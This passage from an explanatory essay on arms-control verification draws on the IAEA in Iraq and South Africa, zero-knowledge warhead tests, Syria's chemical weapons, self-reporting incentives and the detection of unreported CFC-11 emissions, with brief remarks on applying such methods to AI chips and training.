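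Some evidence is much harder to fake than other evidence. A government that can issue genuine shipping records can also issue false ones, but it can't fake a destroyed bomber with documents alone. Physical evidence is more reliable when the verifier chooses what to inspect or when to inspect it, because the inspected party then has less opportunity to prepare a substitute.

The weakest premise behind this requirement is that a compliant party would produce the evidence. A state that has kept its promise may still refuse out of pride, because the request comes from an enemy, or because it fears exposing its weakness, as Khrushchev did. After the Gulf War, the Security Council demanded that Iraq prove it had disarmed, and Iraq failed to prove that it no longer had weapons it had in fact given up.

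### How much to conclude

Suppose 2,000 parties must prove their compliance and 5 percent of them, or 100, are violators, of whom 95 fail to produce a proof and five forge one. If 5 percent of the 1,900 compliant parties also fail to produce a proof, because they lost records or missed a deadline, then another 95 parties lack one. Half of the 190 parties without a proof are violators, so a missing proof raises the probability that a party is in violation from 5 to 50 percent.

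Now suppose that 30 percent of the compliant parties withhold the proof to protect secrets. This makes 570 innocent failures and still only 95 guilty ones, so a party without a proof has a 95 in 665 chance of being a violator, or about 14 percent. The general formula is

P(violation | no proof) = pv / (pv + (1 − p)h)

where p is the probability of a violation before the verifier looks for the proof, v is the share of violators who fail to produce one, and h is the share of compliant parties who fail. The numbers here are invented, as nobody has measured these shares for an arms agreement. Even so, the calculation shows that the verifier needs to know how often innocent parties fail, which is easy to forget when the party in question is a rival.

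Asking again does not always give a verifier better evidence. A state that refused in order to protect a secret will refuse again for the same reason, so the second refusal adds almost no evidence. A 14 percent probability of a violation does not justify calling a party a violator, but it is nearly three times the original suspicion and may well justify an inspection.

Proofs remain reliable even when some honest parties withhold theirs out of secrecy. In the first case, five of the 1,810 parties that produced a proof were violators. In the second, it was five of 1,335. Both are well under 1 percent. Forgery makes a proof less reassuring. If half of the violators could forge one, and 5 percent of the compliant parties failed to produce one, 2.7 percent of the parties with a proof would be violators, so the proof would only reduce the verifier's suspicion from 5 percent to roughly half that.

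An agreement can make a missing proof more informative by punishing it severely, so that fewer compliant parties withhold one. But this also punishes the compliant parties that still do. It seems better to remove their reason for refusing, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with covers and half-open doors. If such measures reduced the share of compliant parties that refuse from 30 to 10 percent, the probability of a violation after a missing proof would rise from 14 to 33 percent, without harsher penalties.

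### Proving that a warhead is genuine

Compliance is particularly difficult to prove for nuclear warheads. An owner can show the outside of a missile or bomber, but if two states agreed to dismantle warheads, the inspectors would need to know that the containers held real warheads and not dummies. The measurements that could settle this would also reveal the warheads' design. Engineers have tried using a machine that measures the object and shows only a green or red light. Neither side has much reason to trust the machine, because the host could have rigged the light and the inspector could have planted a device that records the measurements.

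In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a different solution in the *Nature* paper *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers invented these proofs in the 1980s for mathematical statements, and researchers have since proposed them for claims about AI training.

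The Princeton group has explained the idea with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to convince Bob that they contain the same number of marbles, without telling him the number. Suppose each cup holds 30. She secretly puts 70 marbles into each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. He finds 100 in both, as he expected if Alice was honest, so he learns nothing from the count about how many marbles each cup held.

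If Alice is lying and the cups hold 30 and 40, she has to prepare buckets with 70 and 60 and hope that Bob matches them the way she wants. Half the time he won't, and he will find 90 marbles in one bucket and 110 in the other. If they repeat this ten times with fresh buckets, her chance of escaping detection every time is less than one in a thousand.

With warheads, neutrons take the place of marbles. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes how an inspection would work and reports a first test. The inspectors need at least one reference warhead they believe is genuine, perhaps one they picked from a missile on active duty, since a state is unlikely to put dummies on the missiles it relies on to deter an attack. The host then claims that the other objects are identical to the reference.

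The detectors are glass tubes filled with a gel containing tiny liquid droplets. When a neutron interacts with a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble, so the number of bubbles shows roughly how many neutrons have hit the tube. The tubes contain no electronics to tamper with. The inspector chooses which tubes to use and can take others home to check that they work as the host says.

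The host first makes neutron images of its warheads in private. A thick or dense part lets fewer neutrons through, so the tube behind it collects fewer bubbles. The host then preloads each tube with the bubbles it will need to reach an agreed total. If the total is 1,200 and the warhead lets through enough neutrons for 700 bubbles at one position, the host puts 500 into that tube. It prepares one set of tubes for each object, including the reference.

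The inspector chooses the angle and energy of the neutron beam. The host brings the prepared sets, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. Both sides measure the strength of the beam with their own instruments. After the exposure, they count the bubbles. Every tube behind a genuine warhead should contain about 1,200, the same as if no object had been in the beam. The counts vary a little by chance, but the size of this variation depends only on the total, so it doesn't reveal the design either. Some tubes behind a dummy contain too many bubbles or too few.

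A host that presents a dummy could prepare a set of tubes to match it. The trick works only if the inspector happens to put that set behind the dummy, or if the test misses the mismatch. With n objects, the host's best chance of escaping is

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

where β is the chance that the test misses a mismatch. For ten objects and β = 0.1, this is 19 percent. Three independent repetitions would reduce it to less than 1 percent.

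A host that cheats has a 50 percent chance of passing a single test of whether two objects are identical. *ZKPs* (2020), a survey of zero-knowledge methods, wrongly gives this figure as the probability that two objects are identical if they pass. If the inspector thought beforehand that there was a 5 percent chance of cheating, and honest hosts always pass, one successful test reduces that chance to about 2.6 percent.

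Philippe and colleagues replaced the warhead with two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under an aluminium hood. They used seven tubes, one angle and one neutron energy, and repeated each measurement ten times. The object identical to the reference produced the flat pattern they expected. They then tried four altered versions. Swapping the arrangement from left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one each changed the counts by more than chance could plausibly explain.

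The fourth change replaced one steel cube with aluminium. In 1.3 percent of tests, a genuine object would deviate at least as much as this dummy did, so whether the inspector catches the dummy depends on the threshold the parties have agreed. If they reject any result that a genuine object would produce less than 5 percent of the time, the dummy fails, but so does one genuine warhead in twenty on each test. At a threshold of 1 percent, the dummy passes. More bubbles or more repetitions would distinguish the dummy from a genuine object more clearly.

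Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian of MIT tested a different method in 2018. They sent high-energy photons through a mock warhead and onto a foil whose composition the host keeps secret. The inspector compares the radiation from the foil with that produced when the reference is in the beam. The method responds to particular isotopes and distinguished depleted uranium from lead. Its detectors are electronic, however, so the parties would again have to worry about tampering. Neither experiment used a real warhead.

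The method also depends on conditions that the experiments did not test. The reference must be genuine, and guards and seals must keep anyone from swapping it before the inspection. Any significant difference between a dummy and a warhead must show up at some angle and energy, which Philippe and colleagues treat as a physical assumption. The inspector must see only the bubble counts and not, for example, measure how radioactive the tubes have become.

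The host's secrets are safe only if it follows the procedure, which includes preparing the tubes correctly. If it puts 550 bubbles into a tube that needed 500, the inspector will see an excess of 50 and may learn something about the design. This discourages cheating, because a host that presents a dummy also risks revealing information. But an honest host that makes a mistake runs the same risk, which could be a reason for it to refuse the test.

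Even a perfect test would show only that the objects in the room are warheads of the declared type. The parties would still need to know how many warheads there are and where they go afterwards. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a prototype for tracking them. Each side commits to its records in encrypted form, so that it cannot change them later. It then uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that the records obey the treaty's rules without revealing sensitive details. The system has run only in simulation. Its proofs concern the records, so inspectors would still have to check that the entries correspond to real warheads.

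## Showing that nothing has been left out

A tracking system of this kind could accurately record every declared warhead while a second stock sat in an unrecorded bunker. The declaration would be correct, because everything in it is true, but incomplete, because it omits the second stock. Inspectors can check correctness by working from the declaration, but to check completeness they have to look for items missing from it.

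Finding one undeclared enrichment plant disproves a state's claim that it has none, but no single piece of evidence can prove the claim. Finding nothing at many sites does make a secret plant less likely. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state has a secret plant, which is equally likely to be at any of 100 sites. If inspectors find nothing at 50 of them, the chance falls to 11 percent. If they find nothing at any of the 100, it falls to zero, but only if the verifier has thought of every possible site. If one secret plant in ten would be somewhere nobody thought of, a chance of about 2.4 percent remains, however carefully the inspectors searched the 100 sites.

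### Iraq before 1991

In the 1970s, Iraq agreed to declare all its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA, and inspectors regularly checked the material at three declared facilities. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023), by an American weapons engineer who later became a deputy leader of the agency's team in Iraq, describes what they missed. For example, a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim was also producing yellowcake, or refined uranium ore. The IAEA did not know this, but the United States did, and bombed the plant on the third night of the 1991 air campaign. After the war, inspectors soon found roughly 400 tonnes of undeclared uranium and many secret facilities.

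The agency had looked only where Iraq told it to. In theory it could have demanded a "special inspection" somewhere else, but Kelley thinks it has practically forfeited this right by hardly ever using it. He counts two minor exceptions, Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused. The agency also lacked the intelligence that some of its members had. Dorn and Scott report that Hans Blix, its director general, argued after the failure in Iraq that members must give it all relevant information, including sensitive satellite intelligence.

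In May 1997, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement. The state must then submit an expanded declaration covering all aspects of its nuclear activities, according to an IAEA summary. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* adds that this includes general plans for the next ten years and imports and exports of equipment for reactors, uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. Such reports help with completeness because one state's report of an export can reveal that another state did not report the purchase.

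The protocol also gives inspectors more access. They can ask to visit a declared site to check for undeclared activity, or another place to resolve a question about whether the declaration is correct and complete. They may come at short notice, in some cases two hours, and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles of nuclear material. Under these rules, inspectors could have asked to visit Al Qaim in the 1980s, but they would still have needed some reason to suspect a fertiliser plant.

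Even a complete declaration covers only what the rules require. In the early 2000s, a Malaysian company made metal parts for Libya's secret enrichment programme. Kelley explains that the safeguards system missed this because the company handled no nuclear material and the parts left Malaysia as ordinary machine parts on false papers.

If a state with an Additional Protocol satisfies the IAEA, the agency draws what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state has remained in peaceful activities. As Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) explains, this means that the agency has found "no indication" of diversion or of undeclared material or activities. The conclusion therefore rests on the results of a thorough search. For 2024, the agency drew it for 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive safeguards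 agreement and an Additional Protocol, and was still evaluating whether anything was undeclared in 61 others, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Most of those 61 are presumably hiding nothing, but evaluating a whole country takes a long time.

### South Africa's account of its uranium

South Africa built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh before its government stopped the programme in November 1989. It dismantled them, melted down their highly enriched uranium and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That October, it declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, including a large stock of highly enriched uranium. It had no duty to say what the uranium had been for, and it did not admit to the bombs until 1993.

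The IAEA's members asked the agency to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete. One plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, had made all the highly enriched uranium, so the inspectors could estimate how much it had produced and compare that with the amount the government had declared.

One way to do this is to compare how much uranium-235 enters an enrichment plant with how much leaves it. Uranium-235 is the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and it makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. The plant creates none of it and only divides the incoming uranium into an enriched product and a much larger remainder, called depleted uranium. The uranium-235 in the two should add up to the amount that went in, and if some is missing, somebody may have hidden it.

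The difficulty is measuring the remainder. In an invented example, a plant receives 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 711 kg of uranium-235. It produces 400 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which contains 360 kg of the uranium-235. The other 351 kg should be in the 99.6 tonnes of depleted uranium, making up about 0.35 percent of it. If the operator's measurement of that percentage is off by 0.02 percentage points, about 20 kg will seem to be missing or surplus, which is close to the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb.

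*South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (IAEA, 1992) reports that the agency's team found apparent discrepancies at the Pelindaba plant and at a second plant, which made reactor fuel. The operator had measured its enriched uranium to the standards of the time but had no formal system for checking its measurements of depleted uranium, which it considered nearly worthless. The discrepancies could therefore have come from careless accounting, but they could also have concealed enough enriched uranium for one or two bombs.

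South Africa first offered the operating records of the closed Pelindaba plant. The inspectors considered these insufficient, so South Africa added accounts of its nuclear material, figures on imports, its own past estimates of missing material and data on electricity consumption since 1980. Safeguards agreements require operators to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors checked the data at random and studied in detail the periods when production had fluctuated. The electricity data, the registers of incoming and outgoing uranium and the records of which parts of the plant had been running agreed with one another.

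The team returned four more times. Its next report, *The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993), says that a detailed review of certain operating and shutdown periods had substantially reduced the discrepancy at Pelindaba. The team also used thousands of records to estimate how much the plant could have produced, and found it "reasonable to conclude" that this matched the declared amount. The records all came from the operator, so the estimate was not fully independent. But to hide a bomb's worth of uranium, South Africa would have had to falsify several kinds of records consistently over about fifteen years, starting long before it expected inspectors.

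The inspectors learned less from access alone. In 1992, they asked to see a military target range at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert and were allowed in. They found a corrugated metal building, which their hosts described as an air force store and workshop. They took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing there. Their report that year does not mention the two shafts that South Africa had dug at Vastrap in the 1970s for underground nuclear tests. South Africa had never used the shafts, so the finding was correct, but the inspectors left without knowing what the site was for.

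After South Africa revealed the programme, inspectors went to every facility they asked to see. They traced the highly enriched uranium that the bomb makers had received and found that all of it had come back. Other parts of the account remained incomplete. The government had finished destroying the programme's technical documents on 23 March 1993, the day before the president's announcement. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the programme, or how the first device was taken apart. South Africa also kept its foreign suppliers and its delivery systems off limits. Kelley, who investigated the weapons claim for the IAEA, says these limits did not stop the team from settling the question.

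Heinonen (2014) notes in *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that checks on the completeness of low-enriched uranium production continued after the 1993 report. The agency first drew its broader conclusion for South Africa in 2010, and inspectors were still working out the contents of some highly enriched waste in 2012. In the meantime, the agency had lost its own files on the day-to-day work in the country. Kelley writes that some turned up in 2008 and that somebody shredded them.

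### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Several of the IAEA's inspectors in South Africa were also working in Iraq, on very different terms. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors could visit any place and question anyone. The Council kept economic sanctions in force while questions remained unresolved.

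Iraq lied in its first nuclear declaration, which was a few paragraphs long and described only what the IAEA had been inspecting before the war. In the summer of 1991, it secretly destroyed much of its chemical and biological stock and many missiles, with no inspectors present and without adequate records. This was disarmament, but Iraq had little evidence of it, and the inspectors it had just deceived had no reason to take its word.

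The nuclear inspectors got further than the others because they obtained documents. In September 1991, they raided two office buildings in Baghdad and found two progress reports on the weapons programme, which guided their work for years. Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a car park for several days before letting them leave with the papers. In 1995, the head of the former nuclear weapons programme defected to Jordan, and Iraq handed over many documents it had withheld. Iraq's nuclear declaration grew through several versions to hundreds of pages, and inspectors eventually judged it largely complete.

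The inspectors also destroyed evidence themselves. They feared that their mission might end at any moment, so they blew up buildings and broke up centrifuge parts before examining them properly. When they later asked about one of these buildings, the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known what it was if they blew it up.

In November 2002, as the United States threatened to invade, the Security Council demanded a full declaration from Iraq. Iraq delivered about 12,000 pages on 7 December, much of it material it had submitted before. Blix, who now led the UN's chemical, biological and missile inspectors, told the Council on 27 January 2003 that major questions were still unanswered. Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, but according to an Iraqi air force document it had dropped only 13,000. The 6,500 bombs unaccounted for could have held about 1,000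 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq also said it had produced about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991, but it had no convincing evidence of the destruction.

Blix did not claim that these weapons existed. The gap could have meant 6,500 hidden bombs or bad bookkeeping during a long war. By 2003 Iraq had few ways left to show which, because it could not produce any bombs it had already used or anthrax it had poured away.

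Iraq did have evidence to offer about its nuclear activities. The United States claimed that certain aluminium tubes were for centrifuges. Inspectors searched the files of the Iraqi trading companies that had ordered the tubes and found that they were for rockets. They also found that some suspicious magnets were for loudspeakers. The inspectors copied whole hard drives and calculated a digital fingerprint that would change if anybody altered a single bit. They left a second copy with the Iraqis under seal. Each side could therefore check that the other had not tampered with the records.

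After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American search effort, found no stockpiles, only a small number of old chemical shells and rockets. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stock in 1991. Kelley says the group also confirmed virtually everything the IAEA's team had reported about the absence of a nuclear programme. The old munitions meant that Iraq's account was, strictly speaking, still incomplete, but they were nothing like the arsenal the invading governments had described.

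Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed when the questions would end. Informants claimed that Iraq had buried enriched uranium in graveyards and hidden weapons factories under Saddam Hussein's palaces. Inspectors searched the palaces in 1998 and found no factories, but informants could always suggest another place. Kelley accuses the United States of pressing the team to keep minor issues open because nobody was ever likely to resolve them. He was a leader of that team and so is not a neutral witness, but what the Americans found after the invasion largely supports him.

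### Syria since 2013

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avert American air strikes after a chemical attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By the end of 2014, the declared stock had left the country for destruction, and a joint OPCW-United Nations mission had ended. The OPCW kept asking about inconsistencies, and Syria kept changing its answers, amending its declaration 17 times by 2021. When Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised were still open.

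Each amendment made Syria's declaration more complete but also showed that the previous version had been wrong. The chemical attacks were stronger evidence against the declaration. The OPCW found that Syria had repeatedly used chemical weapons during the civil war, including after it had supposedly given up its whole stock, which meant it had kept some or made more.

Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that Assad's government had declared weapons at 26 locations, and that the OPCW has reason to believe there were about 100 more. In May 2026, with the new government's help, inspectors reached several of these undeclared locations and found dozens of bombs and rockets. Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those used at Ltamenah in 2017 and 25 munitions like those fired at Ghouta in 2013, according to Arab 48 (2026).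 The authorities arrested 18 suspects, some of them former major generals, as JNS's *Dozens more Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports.

In August, Syrian authorities destroyed 42 aerial bombs, and the OPCW confirmed it. This was the first such destruction since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). In early November, an OPCW team identified equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons. According to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents and helped inspectors interview witnesses and enter places they could not reach before.

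Syria's new government has good reason to reveal what Assad hid, so its willingness is not really in doubt, but it did not run the programme. It has to reconstruct what happened from papers, prisoners and searches, much as the inspectors do, and it could honestly sign a declaration that leaves out a bunker it doesn't know about.

### What made absence believable

South Africa had far better evidence than Iraq, largely because its engineers kept records at the time for reasons unrelated to inspections. They needed to know how much uranium the plant had produced and how much electricity it had used. An account that a state writes after being accused is worth much less, because the state can fit it to what the accuser already knows.

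Records are also more convincing when an outsider has estimated what they should contain. At Pelindaba, that estimate came from the plant's capacity, and for undeclared AI chips it could come from the output of chip factories. In Iraq, the discrepancy of 6,500 bombs emerged because one document gave a different total from the declaration. With such an estimate, the verifier can judge how much could be missing and how worried to be. Without one, even an honest state can only respond to rumours as they arise.

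A good count goes out of date as soon as nobody is watching the material. Keeping the material under seal or observation until it was destroyed in front of a witness would have answered the question about Iraq's anthrax in 1991. Kelley argues that even the remains should be kept as evidence, since in Iraq they disappeared once inspectors stopped accounting for them. But keeping them conflicts with another aim of disarmament, leaving nobody able to rebuild the weapon. In South Africa, the IAEA's own team recommended destroying the remaining parts and drawings that could reveal the bomb's design, and the archive records after three months. Records can be dangerous too, as when an American army office published part of a draft of Iraq's nuclear declaration, which contained sensitive information about bomb design.

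None of this helps much if inspectors can only visit declared places. But the right to go anywhere is useful mainly when they have information about where to look, as Vastrap and the Iraqi graveyards show in different ways. Inspectors can test for some activities from far away because they leave traces, but they have no comparable test for a crate of old shells. The IAEA sampled Iraq's waterways for signs of secret plutonium production and found none, which was evidence about a large part of the country.

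### Whether detection has to be certain

An agreement may not need proof that nothing has been left out if the verifier can make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an American government analysis of the Additional Protocol, says that the Protocol's greater risk of early detection is meant to deter states from starting a secret weapons programme.

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if it is caught, and the chance of being caught is p. Cheating is a bad bet when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, which means that

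p > G / (G + L)

If the loss from being caught is four times the gain from success, a chance of detection above 20 percent is enough to deter cheating. The cumulative chance of detection also grows over the years, which helps the verifier, as in the example of overloaded missiles under New START.

This is a good answer to anyone who rejects an agreement because some violation might go unnoticed. It suits a large enrichment programme, which needs buildings, imports and staff for years, but it is less convincing when the penalty is weak. The OPCW publicly doubted Assad's declaration for a decade, and he still kept the weapons. Inspectors can raise p, but L depends on what other governments are willing to do.

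It also works poorly for weapons that already exist when the agreement begins. Their owner doesn't have to buy, build or test anything, so there may be no activity to detect. Hiding a few dozen bombs takes only a storeroom and some people who keep quiet. In Syria, inspectors reached such bombs only after the government that had hidden them was gone.

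## Why parties report, and when they report falsely

Syria's new government is reporting on its predecessor, so it has little to lose by being honest. A party that has itself broken an agreement must weigh what it would lose by admitting this against what might happen if it keeps quiet.

### The price of owning up

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when violators of ordinary laws, such as environmental and safety rules, would report themselves. Suppose a factory that spills chemicals faces a fine of 100 and has a 10 percent chance of getting caught. Hiding the spill costs it 10 on average. If the fine for reporting a spill is 9.90, a risk-neutral factory, which cares only about average cost, will report it. The lower fine hardly weakens deterrence, because a careless factory already expected to pay about 10.

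The authority also saves work. Suppose it finds 1,000 spills and doesn't know who caused them. To catch one culprit in ten, it has to solve 100 cases. If 800 culprits own up, it needs to solve only 20 of the remaining 200 to keep the chance of catching each one at 10 percent. Kaplow and Shavell add that owning up replaces an uncertain punishment with a certain one, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk.

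States rarely pay fines, and they differ from the factory in a more important way. The factory has already saved money by being careless, and it keeps that money when it reports. A state that declares a secret weapons programme normally has to give the programme up. As before, G is the state's gain from cheating, L its loss if caught and p the chance of being caught. Let r be the penalty for owning up. Staying silent is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, and owning up is worth −r. The state therefore does better to own up only if

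r < pL − (1 − p)G

If L is 100 and p is 10 percent, a state with a programme worth 5 would accept a penalty of up to 5.5. If the programme is worth 20, the right-hand side is −8, so even a full pardon is not enough and other governments would have to offer the state something in return. The right-hand side is positive only when detection is already likely enough to make cheating not worth the risk, so leniency can't replace detection.

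So states should be most likely to admit cheating when their circumstances have changed since they started. If an insider defects and p rises to 40 percent, the state with the programme worth 20 would accept any penalty below 28. Iraq's release of nuclear documents after the 1995 defection fits this pattern. The programme may also have lost its value, as South Africa's had by the time the country admitted it had built bombs.

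For states, the obvious replacement for the smaller fine is lenient treatment of corrected declarations. An agreement could provide that a party has not committed a breach if it corrects a false entry before anyone questions it, or that it gets time and help to put things right. This leniency should end once inspectors start asking questions, since otherwise a party could cheat until they came close to the truth and then confess to get lenient treatment. The agreement should probably also require the correction to be complete. Assad's government amended its declaration many times but never fully corrected it.

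The factory can hide a spill by saying nothing, but a party that has to fill in a form every year must either admit a violation or lie. If somebody checks the form and the agreement punishes the lie separately, with another 50 on top of the fine of 100, the average fine for hiding a violation rises from 10 to 15.

### Reports that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has banned the development and possession of biological weapons since 1975. In 1986, its members agreed to exchange information every year to reduce suspicion. The forms they submit now cover research laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, publications, laws, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), the convention has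 189 members but no international organisation to implement it. The unit provides administrative support, and in 2022 the members decided to increase its staff from three to four.

Participation in the BWC's confidence-building measures has grown. The United Nations' *Championing disarmament* (2025) counts 17 reports in 1987, 105 in 2023, a record 113 in 2024, and 108 for 2025 by 12 September of that year. About two members in five still file nothing. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, mentions a lack of analysis, restricted access to many of the reports, and doubts about whether they are complete and accurate.

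The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention from the beginning but ran a large secret weapons programme. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies* that defectors exposed the programme, not the convention's own arrangements. The first defector, the biologist Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in 1989, after Moscow had begun filing annual reports. In 1992, Russia used the form on past programmes to admit that the Soviet Union had worked on offensive biological weapons. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed and Western governments knew about the programme from defectors, so the admission did Moscow much less harm than it would have a few years earlier. Outside experts considered even this admission incomplete.

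Preparing the forms can still help governments carry out the treaty at home, according to CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings. For example, a health ministry has to find out where its high-security laboratories are before it can list them. Members disagree about voluntary transparency beyond the forms. Some regard it as a distraction from negotiating real verification, and others as a way to try out ideas for it. Members negotiated a protocol that included visits to declared facilities, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

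The UN asks governments to report their imports and exports of tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons to its Register of Conventional Arms, set up in 1991. In 2024, the UN's disarmament office received reports from 69 states, or 36 percent of UN members. Eight of these states reported that they had no transfers. Western European and similar states sent 26 of the reports, African states sent eight, and Asian and Pacific states sent seven.

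Even so, UNODA estimates that the Register covers around 90 percent of the world's arms trade by volume, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. Other governments learn more from one major exporter's report than from dozens by countries that sell nothing. But the estimate doesn't measure the reports' accuracy, and an exporter that wants to hide a delivery can leave it out of its report. The importer's report could reveal the omission, but most countries don't file one.

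A legal duty to report doesn't ensure that countries do so. Members of the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, must report their arms imports and exports by 31 May each year. By late August 2026, they had submitted 70 of the 115 reports due for 2025, or 61 percent, according to *Status of Reporting* (Nijs 2026), an update from the treaty's secretariat. By Nijs's figures, the Register had received 72 reports for the same year, from about 37 percent of UN members. Countries that joined the treaty were probably more willing to disclose their arms trade anyway, so the legal duty may explain only part of the difference.

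Many missing reports probably have little to do with cheating. Between March and August 2026, the treaty's secretariat received 11 overdue reports, some for years as far back as 2017, all from the Bahamas, Samoa and the Seychelles. These three island states probably reported late because their officials lacked the time or help to fill in the forms. They were very unlikely to have been concealing an arms build-up.

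### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its 198 parties are all 193 UN members, four other states and the European Union. By 30 September each year, every party must report how much of each controlled chemical it produced, imported and exported the previous year. In recent years all but a few have done so, a far better record than that of the arms reports.

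Money is part of the explanation. Since the early 1990s, richer parties have paid into a Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries replace the chemicals and pays for small government offices, known as ozone units, that collect the data. A state that doesn't report makes it harder for the Fund to plan and approve projects there. Each ozone unit also has staff whose job includes filing the report, and a small country's foreign ministry often lacks such staff.

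A missing report also has consequences. A committee of ten parties reviews the data, asks for explanations and recommends what to do about a party in breach. The parties usually respond with a timetable and assistance, but they can also issue a caution or suspend some of a country's rights under the treaty, including trading rights.

The procedure even lets a state report itself in advance if it expects to miss a target despite its best efforts. In 1995, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine admitted that they would not stop using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the 1996 deadline. The other parties asked for more data, restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals and supported international funding for the phase-out. Russia resented the restrictions but got the money, and it ended its CFC production in 2000. This is close to the leniency in Kaplow and Shavell's model, with money and extra time in place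 of a smaller fine. But Russia could hardly have hidden its CFC industry for long, so it lost little by reporting itself.

States can also have reason to exaggerate in their reports. The treaty measures each developing country's cuts from a baseline of its own past consumption. A country that overstates its baseline gets higher limits later, and checks designed to find hidden production won't detect the overstatement.

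### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. The parties agreed to end its production worldwide by 2010, and reported production had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators were still releasing the gas, so scientists expected its concentration in the air to fall steadily over decades.

Scientists can estimate CFC-11 emissions from how fast its concentration in the air falls. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys roughly 2 percent of the CFC-11 in the air each year. Between 2002 and 2012, the concentration fell by a little under 1 percent a year, so new emissions must have replaced slightly more than 1 percent each year. If the decline slows while sunlight destroys the same share, emissions must have risen.

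In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, give or take about 5,000 tonnes. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north. At Mauna Loa in Hawaii, high readings of CFC-11 had begun to coincide with high readings of other industrial chemicals.

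The team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again without reporting it, after considering two innocent explanations. Changes in the movement of air between the upper and lower atmosphere could have slowed the gas's decline, and the team found that this might account for up to half of the apparent increase. Builders might also have released more of the gas from old foam by demolishing more buildings, but the team concluded that past production could not explain the rise.

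The remote stations could not locate the source precisely. In 2019, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues combined wind models with frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which receive air from the Chinese mainland, to work out where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Nobody has located the rest with confidence, because much of the world has no suitable station nearby.

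The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in July 2018 that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. They used it because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The Chinese government inspected foam makers and closed some illegal production sites, but the amounts it found were much smaller than the atmospheric data implied.

Emissions then fell quickly. In 2021, Montzka's group reported that global emissions had dropped by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. A second team led by Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University in South Korea found that emissions from eastern China had returned to their pre-2013 level. The timing suggests that exposure and the crackdown worked, although the measurements alone cannot show why the factories stopped.

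China's reports were wrong, but there is no public evidence that the central government knew this. It may have honestly reported the figures it received from licensed producers, while small illegal plants reported nothing. The parties expressed serious concern in November 2018 and asked for more information, but their decision did not name China.

The false reports were still useful because other evidence could contradict them, just as a satellite photograph of a missile at an undeclared site contradicts a list of missile sites. Every government had declared almost no production, so a rise in emissions too large for old equipment to explain meant that at least one declaration was false. But the first publication came more than five years after the rise began, and the foam made in the meantime will keep releasing CFC-11 for decades.

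### Warships that weighed more than declared

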